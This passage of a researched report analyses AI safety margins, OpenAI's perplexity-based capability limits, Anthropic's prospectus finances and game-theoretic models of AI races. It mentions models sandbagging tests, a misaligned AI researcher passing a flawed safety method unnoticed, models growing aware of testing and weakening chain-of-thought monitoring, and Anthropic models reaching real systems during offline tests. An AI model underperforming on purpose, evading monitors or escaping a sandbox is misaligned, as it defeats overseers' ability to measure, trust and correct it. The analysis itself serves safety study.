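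*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is more sceptical, arguing that the approach has practical and theoretical shortcomings and would run into the same kind of alignment failures as agents. Fornasiere and colleagues were still testing the components at increasing scales. For now, Scientist AI is a plausible way to widen the safety range, but no finished system yet shows how useful it would be.

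Narrow systems are a less ambitious option. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting a system's knowledge to one field, restricting its actions, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. Such systems may still achieve a lot. Ngo points out in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI solved several grand challenges, including chess, with far less generality than people had expected. But a narrow system isn't early AGI, and it is poorly suited to an AI company's own research, which combines programming, experimental design and judgement about what is worth trying.

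### Researchers slightly better than people

Carlsmith is especially interested in automated alignment researchers, AI systems that would significantly help make stronger ones safe. A former OpenAI team planned to build such a researcher at roughly human level, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. These systems would have to be capable enough to widen the safety range while staying within it.

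The plan works only if safety research keeps up with capabilities. Suppose a developer's frontier starts 6 points inside its safety range. Each new generation of models moves the frontier up by 5 points, and the safety work done with those models widens the range by 3. The margin shrinks to 4 points, then 2, and is gone after three generations. To stay within the range, the developer has to slow the frontier's growth or speed up its safety work.

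Pachocki thinks AI will contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to make it safe to speed up model training as much as possible. One reason is that training improvements produce a score that a computer can check, while safety research often depends on judgement, where METR found models weaker.

People also have to be able to trust the results. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Amodei calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but warns that developers may not be able to trust its work. He also says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. A misaligned AI researcher could recommend a safety method with a flaw its supervisors wouldn't notice, and the developer would then overestimate the range of capability levels that are both useful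 and safe.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI has suggested using monitoring to keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, so that the misaligned ones never become capable enough to endanger the world. thezvi objects that this would require capping the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

Slightly superhuman researchers therefore seem useful and perhaps manageable for a while. It is much less certain that they could make the next, more dangerous generation safe before a developer built it.

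### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI publicly tried to define a cap in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed one in an essay dated 22 November, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, followed with a broader proposal on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

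OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligence can exceed people, reasoning that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

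These limits wouldn't stop anyone at early AGI, because they would allow superhuman systems but restrict how far those systems surpass people. Diario TI points out that neither this proposal nor Amodei's rival proposal, which relies on law, would halt AI development.

OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens, let *pᵢ* be the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

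log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p₁* + log *p₂* + … + log *p_N*)

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A lower value means better predictions. If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, their product is 1/16. The perplexity is the fourth root of 16, which is 2, and the log-perplexity is about 0.69. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

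Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its internal code. The third column below converts them to the typical (geometric mean) probability a model gave the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
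| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that major new abilities have repeatedly appeared as the number fell, even though the differences look small. The measure has remained informative from one generation to the next, while ordinary benchmarks become too easy within a few years. It would also track progress regardless of how much of the research AI had done. He wants developers to agree not to cross a set limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

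OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can reliably tell what a model is doing. Companies currently rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models improve, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained. He suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as one milestone. Developers would then stop until they had a better way to monitor models, which makes sense if they can no longer tell what the models are doing.

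### What perplexity misses

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because they use different test texts and training data, and they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of −log *pᵢ*) of 200. If one model's tokenizer divides the text into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token removes this difference, giving both models about 0.29 bits per byte.

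Microsoft compared its MAI-2 Base directly with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's test set, with permission, and the same tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, quoted by thezvi, reported a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to that of the GPT-5.6 Sol base model. He called access to the test set a special case and suggested that laboratories might need to report bits per byte in future. They would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

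Perplexity also does not reflect gains from reasoning at run time, which is a more serious problem for a safety limit. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, had about the same perplexity. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and other training after the prediction stage. A cap set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would hardly have restricted that progress.

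The number also doesn't show where danger begins. Yudkowsky said that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the scale. Pachocki agrees that nobody could have predicted this, and he doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

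Equal steps on the scale may not bring equal gains in ability either. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so log-perplexity can't fall to zero, but nobody knows its minimum. If the minimum were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove about 44% of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same step would remove only about 15%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum.

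Perplexity seems useful for tracking one company's progress at the prediction stage, and a sudden fall would justify extra testing. It would be a poor limit without other evaluations, as OpenAI recognises, because a developer could make a model much more capable through further training and more computing time in use without changing its perplexity. The proposal also doesn't set an initial limit or specify who would check compliance.

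### How far below the line should a developer aim?

Even with a better measure and a known danger level, a developer would need a safety margin. For example, a developer might use a general capability index on which the frontier rises 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, and its measurement error might be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. It would train a model until its best estimate of the model's capability was some distance below the danger level, then stop.

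| Margin below the line | Chance the model is really above it | Progress given up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | None |
| 3 points | About 16% | 2.4 months |
| 6 points | About 2% | 4.8 months |
| 9 points | About 0.1% | 7.2 months |

A 3-point margin is one standard deviation, which leaves a risk of about 16% under a normal distribution. The first few months of restraint reduce the risk by far the most. Increasing the margin from zero to 6 points removes about 48 percentage points of risk, while the next 3 points remove about 2.

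The example assumes that the developer knows where the danger line is. If the developer is also uncertain about the line, with an independent standard deviation of 4 points, the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. A 6-point margin then leaves a risk of about 12%. To return the risk to about 2%, the developer would have to aim 10 points below its best estimate, which means giving up eight months of progress.

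Errors may also be consistently in one direction. If a model underperforms in tests, so that its score is 3 points too low on average, a 6-point margin is really a 3-point margin, and the risk goes back up to 16%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because they would have the same bias.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects more fundamentally that benchmark scores can rank models, but a small difference in score may reflect a huge or tiny difference in real ability. A 6-point margin could therefore be comfortable at one part of the scale, while a single training improvement could cross it at another.

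Faster progress shortens the delay a margin causes, but it also reduces the margin's protection if the developer starts scaling again. At 1.9 times the assumed pace, the increase METR estimated for Anthropic's models, a 6-point margin would equal only about 2.5 months of progress. At the assumed pace, a company with a three-month lead could keep a 3-point margin and stay ahead of its nearest rival, but a 6-point margin would put it almost two months behind.

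## What does a developer gain or lose by holding back?

How much a developer loses by giving up a few months of progress depends on what it would have done with that progress. In the simplest case, rivals act as they would have anyway, and the developer weighs lost revenue, slower research and less influence against fewer accidents and lawsuits and more trust.

Anthropic has disclosed more about this trade-off than its rivals because on 26 October 2026, a few weeks before listing its shares, it published a prospectus describing its finances and risks to possible investors. The State of AI points out that a company is legally liable for such statements, so they are probably better evidence than an essay by its chief executive. But liability also encourages a company to list every risk its lawyers can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list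 a great many (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A warning in the prospectus therefore doesn't show that Anthropic considers the event likely.

### What new models earn

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | Annual accounts, audited |
| 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts, audited |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, audited |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | Interim accounts in the prospectus |
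| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | Reported by Bloomberg |

US rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not the interim ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives the figures up to June, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives the Bloomberg figure. OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially in June, and according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Altman has signalled that the listing won't go ahead. Outsiders therefore have no comparable accounts for OpenAI, though Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's losses grew in a quarter when Anthropic made a small operating profit.

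Most of Anthropic's customers pay according to how much they use its models, so a customer that prefers a rival's new model can move its spending quickly. Anthropic tells investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

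Anthropic's third quarter gives a rough idea of how much a developer's revenue depends on having the best model. Its revenue grew by 45%, after multiplying by about 2.5 in the second quarter (working back from the reported figures). thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models having been weaker relative to its rivals', and expected a better fourth quarter after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. Other causes are possible, including seasonal demand. Since revenue still grew by 45% in a bad quarter, many of Anthropic's customers don't leave as soon as a rival has a better model.

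### Research, money and influence

A new model is also useful to the company that built it. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's claims that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration suggests that progress has increased by less than code output.

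Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" to mean recursive self-improvement. thezvi reads the prospectus as making this the core business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. If that reading is right, a company that gave up internal use of its AI would lose its path to recursive self-improvement as well as the savings on programmers.

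Money is a less immediate constraint. By the end of June Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its share offering then brought in another $81 billion. It could survive a delay much longer than six weeks without running out of money.

Anthropic's computing commitments, however, pressure it to keep growing for a decade, though they don't make a short delay especially costly. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, put its cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of them impossible to cancel. (thezvi's own total for Anthropic's computing commitments is about $800 billion.) The Journal's figure works out to $45 billion to $64 billion a year, or roughly $5 billion to $7 billion for every six weeks, whether or not Anthropic trains anything. A delay wastes this money only if the computers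 stand idle, and they can serve customers or run safety experiments in the meantime.

A developer at the frontier can also offer researchers the strongest models to work with, and politicians are more likely to ask its opinion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* describes Anthropic's view that it has to make AI more powerful to make it safer.

Developers may also gain financially from influencing the rules. Amodei called for a law requiring government testing, evaluators inside companies and a wait of 60 to 90 days for new models. Tech Trenches objected that a company with $81 billion from its listing could easily bear these costs, while a smaller developer trying to catch up would have to pay the same amount with far less money. This doesn't show that Amodei's motive is commercial. He wants the law to apply only to developers at or near the frontier,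 and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, even though weaker liability would have helped Anthropic much more directly.

It is unclear how much influence a developer would lose by falling slightly behind. thezvi notes that Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second or joint first place. If so, a developer might lose almost no influence by delaying a few weeks, though perhaps nobody would be interested in the example of a company that fell a year behind.

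### What caution can earn

Developers that don't hold back voluntarily may have to stop anyway. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. It then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training environments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A planned delay could prevent an unplanned one, so a developer may lose less time overall than the planned delay takes.

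Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says a safety failure could hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and damaged trust among business customers. Anthropic also warns that people harmed by its models could sue it. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question for investors is how misbehaving models affect Anthropic's ability to scale.

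Some of the benefit of a developer's caution goes to its competitors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, quotes a passage in which Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. A careful company can therefore suffer for a careless rival's accident. It also pays for its precautions alone, while its rivals share the benefit of fewer scandals in the industry.

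Amodei thinks safety also attracts customers. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. Anthropic's growth fits this claim, but it also coincided with the release of its programming agent, Claude Code, and customers may have wanted the best programming agent. Even if Amodei is right, Cotra's objection still applies, because customers can reward only the behaviour they see.

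He hopes for a larger effect that he calls the "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and the market pushes others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

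Dario Amodei gave another example in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. After Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, he said, the other companies followed within months. He also said that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that this "had real commercial consequences". Nobody can know what Anthropic would have earned by launching first, but the company evidently survived the missed opportunity, since its revenue grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025.

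thezvi has two objections to the race to the top. Candidates may name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which gives the rejected company a false impression of what attracts staff. More importantly, Anthropic builds ever stronger models in order to stay influential, which encourages others to do the same. If the practices that spread aren't good enough to make those models safe, the exchange is a bad one.

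A reputation for safety can also become a liability. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation and quit the same year. He told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving, according to The State of AI. Staff who join for safety reasons give a company an incentive to keep its promises, since they can leave publicly if it doesn't.

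### The price of six weeks

Anthropic told investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. It didn't disclose how much it spends on safety, and it described the returns as unclear. According to a blog post reported by The Indian Express, safety work received 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development during a sample week in July. Doubling that share for a year would take about as much computing power from other research as a delay of a little over three weeks.

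The immediate cost of a six-week delay can be estimated as

lost revenue = annual revenue × share that depends on the newest model × 6/52

Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives an annual figure of $67.2 billion. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of this the company would forgo while the new model was unavailable, so the values below are assumptions.

| Assumed share | Revenue lost in six weeks |
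|---|---|
| 10% | $0.8 billion |
| 25% | $1.9 billion |
| 50% | $3.9 billion |

These figures overstate the loss in one way, because revenue isn't profit and serving fewer requests takes fewer computers. They could also understate it. If all of Anthropic's growth came from new models and the whole schedule slipped by six weeks, then at the third quarter's growth rate its revenue would stay about 16% lower than otherwise for as long as that growth lasted. On $67.2 billion, that is more than $10 billion a year. Losing an average top-five customer would cost about $3.4 billion a year, but whether customers leave depends mostly on what rivals offer.

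In November 2026, Anthropic delayed only the first stage of training its next model. Its existing products stayed on sale, so the delay probably cost it little or no revenue at the time and will hurt it later, when the next model arrives late.

Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced a training delay, but the rise is not good evidence that investors reward restraint. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares gained $14.57, or 15.9%, that day and closed at $106.45. According to Tech Trenches, the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy them. Investors had also known since October that Anthropic had postponed this kind of training by more than a month, and the shares had been trading for only eleven days.

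The cost is also too small to detect in a daily share price. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion before the listing, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. A loss of $1.9 billion is about 0.13% of that, which would have taken roughly 12 cents off the previous day's share price, compared with a movement of more than $14.

### Whose losses count?

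Suppose that Anthropic could skip a six-week delay and gain $1.9 billion, but that doing so would add a small probability *r* of a disaster. Let *G* be the gain and *L* the loss if the disaster happens. Skipping the delay pays as long as *rL* is smaller than *G*, so the break-even risk is

*r* = *G* / *L*

The company's owners can lose at most the value of their shares, assumed here to be $1.5 trillion, but other people can lose much more.

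| Whose losses count | Assumed loss | Extra risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the owners' | $1.5 trillion | About 1 in 770 |
| The owners', plus $1 trillion of damage to others | $2.5 trillion | About 1 in 1,300 |
| The owners', plus a year of the world's knowledge work | $41.5 trillion | About 1 in 21,000 |
| Everyone's, if everyone dies | $8,000 trillion | About 1 in 4.1 million |

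The $1 trillion figure is the level of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The value of knowledge work, about $40 trillion in 2025, is Anthropic's estimate of its possible market, as Mint reports. The last row uses a value of $1 million for each of 8 billion lives, well below the figures that US agencies use, and excludes future generations. Every row assumes that the lost revenue is pure profit and that the delay would remove the extra risk completely.

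In a moderate disaster, the company would bear more than half of the loss itself, so its owners' interests are fairly close to everyone else's. They diverge widely when the losses would far exceed the company's value. If skipping the delay added a one-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone, the owners would gain $1.9 billion but lose an average of $15 million from the added risk. Everyone together would lose an average of $80 billion. Economists call harm to outsiders like this an externality.

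The calculation leaves out what other people gain when a useful model arrives sooner, which is unfair to the developer. If customers and the public gained ten times as much as the company, the break-even risk in the last row would rise to about 1 in 375,000, still almost 500 times stricter than the owners' limit. The true multiple is very uncertain. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), thinks AI has so far brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology industry. But a model that led to a cure for a common disease could be worth far more than ten times its revenue.

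If AI killed everyone, a developer's owners would die too, but share prices don't account for their lives. thezvi remarks that Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically in that case, so an investor choosing between them can ignore the possibility. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* joked about the problem with a mock prospectus that listed the collapse of civilisation as the first risk factor.

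Selfish owners might still want a delay if the danger is as great as some insiders believe. Semafor reports that one Anthropic employee put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. If a six-week delay cut a 10% risk by even a fiftieth, the risk would fall by 0.2 percentage points, more than the roughly 0.13 points needed to make the delay worthwhile for the owners. The externality matters most for people who think the danger is real but much smaller, or who doubt that six weeks would change it much.

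Anthropic's founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, so public shareholders can't force them to put profit first. The company is also a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to balance its mission against shareholders' returns, according to PitchBook (2026). The founders can therefore accept costs that an ordinary board would refuse. But shareholders also couldn't stop the company if they thought it was taking too much risk. A large index fund might well think so, since it owns much of the rest of the economy and would share in the wider losses.

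### Why internal use is tempting

When a company sells a dangerous product, customers can leave, victims can sue and journalists can test the product. Much of this protection is missing when a company uses a model only for its own research. No customer sees the model fail, and courts get involved only if the harm reaches someone outside the company. The company also benefits immediately, without first building the filters it would need for a public release.

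A developer that uses its model internally is the first to suffer if the model damages the company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Its staff therefore have strong reasons to stop using a model that visibly breaks things, but much weaker reasons to stop using one that does excellent work and passes a hidden flaw to its successor. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that such inherited flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that its use of AI in research may improve its models faster than it can make them safe.

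A company that holds back its best model can also use it to make research progress that nobody else shares, while preventing rivals from studying the model or having their engineers use it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), argues that if the company with the best model wants to slow down recursive self-improvement, it should make sure that its own organisation can't use that model, because otherwise the frontier keeps advancing and the imbalance of power grows. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself and would prefer to open the technology to everyone, but his argument still applies to companies that do want one.

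In November Anthropic adopted a small version of this restriction. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. If the new model would have sped up research by 10%, Anthropic loses about a day and a half of progress by waiting. At 50%, it loses a week. Under a permanent ban, a company would lose far more, because giving up a 50% speedup would mean doing only two thirds of the research it could have done. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research, and that Amodei's announcement doesn't mention anyone checking which jobs use the new model during the 14 days.

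## How does competition change the risk a developer accepts?

While a developer decides whether to hold back, its rivals respond to what it does and to what they expect it to do. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of such races to work out how much risk each side would accept. The models are simple enough to check by hand, and many of the differences between their results come from a few assumptions.

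### Two teams and a lead

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

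A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to the trailing team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to overtake if

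*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of only *D*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The trailing team's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it overtakes the leader or accepts defeat. Doubling the lead cuts the risk to 20%, while doubling the enmity instead raises it to 80%.

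The same payoffs also allow a worse outcome. If the trailing team has already dropped all its precautions, the leader must cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and neither team can then do better by changing only its own choice. The 60% risk is therefore the best the leader can achieve, and only if its rival hasn't already become reckless.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance determines each team's capability. The table applies their formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

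| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case shown. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together, so the leader has less room for precautions. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take big risks, and they are less likely to win against many others.

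Researchers were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable any team is, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close takes risks to stay ahead.

Later work points the other way. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports a 2022 finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Neither result covers whether a rival can see that a developer has stopped, which matters a great deal when developers can respond to each other over time.

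### Does cheaper computing power make a race safer?

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, but it can also make the system harder to keep safe. The number *θ* measures this safety tax. If performance rises by 1% and spending on safety stays the same, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about *θ*%.

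When the developers are identical, making computing power more expensive improves safety if and only if

*θ* > *α*/*β*

where *α* measures how quickly safety improves with computing power and *β* does the same for performance. Suppose both are 0.5, so that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. If *θ* is 1.5, doubling all spending cuts the odds of a safe outcome by about 16%. If *θ* is 0.5, it raises them by about 19%. Cheap computing power is dangerous when performance outruns safety, and helpful otherwise.

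Subsidizing a single developer can also raise or lower safety. A large enough subsidy leaves its rivals barely able to compete and lets it spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy may only bring a trailing developer close enough to threaten the leader, and both then cut corners on safety. In the model, even helping a developer that takes safety somewhat more seriously than its rivals often reduces safety. Such help reliably improves safety only when that difference is large.

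### A disaster that deters nobody

A company facing an uncertain, irreversible investment often benefits from waiting to learn more. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open a real option. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race to AGI can destroy this value even when a mistake would be catastrophic.

Two players can each deploy an AGI worth *V*, at a cost of *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*, which rises as they spend more time on safety research. If it is unsafe, both players lose *D*, which here stands for the cost of the disaster. If the player that didn't deploy gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

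leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from the disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A player therefore prefers to lead whenever *πV* > *I*, however large the disaster would be.

Suppose the system is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 10 and a disaster costs each player 200. A player does better by leading than by following once the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but expects a positive return from leading only above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. At a value of 40, for example, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each would rather lead. If the cost of disaster doubles to 400, the top of the region rises to 112.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5.

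Tan concludes that smaller disasters won't slow a race either, because they don't change the prize for winning it. This contradicts Garfinkel's hope that visible failures would make developers stop. But Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate. In the example, the follower loses 40 only if somebody deploys. If neither player deployed, there would be no disaster and both would get 0, which is better than the −18 from leading.

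The cancellation also requires that a second deployment add no danger, which is true in Tan's model because the game ends with the first. If each of two systems had an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, deploying both would raise the risk from 20% to 36%. A company that joined the race would then reduce its own chance of survival, so the size of the disaster would again affect its choice.

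### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem?

In the earlier example, companies A and B each got 3 if both held back and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it got 4 and the other got 0. If these numbers are treated as amounts, and any racing brings a probability *q* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, then racing alone is worth 4(1 − *q*). This is more than the 3 each gets when both hold back only if *q* is below 25%.

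Below 25%, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Above 25%, each prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. This is a trust problem, also called an assurance or coordination game. Tan's suicide region is a trust problem too, if both players can choose to wait.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND find a similar threshold in a model of rival states. According to Tan, they start from a prisoner's dilemma and find that cooperation becomes stable once the risk of misalignment outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes states before a race begins, whereas the race to AGI is already under way. That is a good reason to expect that trust will be hard to build, but a race can still slow down if each side sees the other slowing.

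The distinction matters because the remedies differ.

| Situation | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival races | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Penalties for racing, or a share of the prize for the loser |
| Trust problem | Hold back | Race | Reliable evidence that the rival is holding back |

Evidence that developer B has stopped gives developer A a reason to stop too if they face a trust problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma A learns only that it can win.

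Even so, developers may need a lot of trust in each other before holding back makes sense. If racing carries a 30% risk of disaster, developer A should hold back only if it is at least 87.5% sure that developer B will too. If the risk is 60%, A needs to be only about 36% sure. Developers who underestimate the danger will therefore need more confidence in each other before they hold back.

Statements by company leaders fit a trust problem better than a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined. He said "I think so", and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These statements are weak evidence, because a leader in a prisoner's dilemma would also like others to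 believe that he would stop.

### When would two companies stop?

In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies improve their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it disappears when both have stopped, and they can keep selling what they have built. While they are level, each compares two rates:

- how fast further progress would raise its profits if its rival stood still
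- how fast further progress exposes those profits to disaster

If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where these rates are equal. At that point, each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and want to stop too.

With one set of values that Fudenberg and Koh use for illustration, the companies reach that point after 3.5 units of progress, while a company whose rival had made no progress would stop after about 1.9. The probability of disaster along the way is about 78% in the race and about 44% for the company without a real competitor. These aren't estimates for AI, but they show that competition can add a lot of risk even when everyone can see everything, and that a monopolist that cares only about profit may accept a very large risk.

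In a second model, published in September, companies can slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that a safety threshold rises steadily at a rate *g*, measured as a fraction of a company's top speed. The companies share a risk of disaster whenever the more capable one is above the threshold. They can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold.

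Let *α* now be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous it is to race:

| Effective hazard | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | The companies race, and prefer racing together to pacing together |
| From there up to (1 − *g*)*α* | Both racing and pacing can sustain themselves |
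| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing can sustain itself, but permanent racing can't |

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched companies each get 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, relative to their initial profits. But in an example with the same effective hazard, a company with a small lead would get slightly less by slowing down while its rival raced (0.340) than by racing on (0.345). This is a trust problem in which both companies could end up racing even though both would do better by pacing.

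When the hazard is low, better trust between companies wouldn't help, because both want to race. The public could still want them to slow down, since the model leaves out harm to anyone except the companies. Someone else would then have to make the companies bear that harm, for example through liability or regulation.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If the threshold rose at 90% of top speed, a company could stay safe while moving almost as fast as it could by racing, so racing would gain it very little. The boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would be far into the region where permanent racing can't last.

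### What if rivals can hide their progress?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* accounts for internal deployment by adding a delay between building a capability and releasing it. During the delay, a company can race in secret while its rival continues to pace itself.

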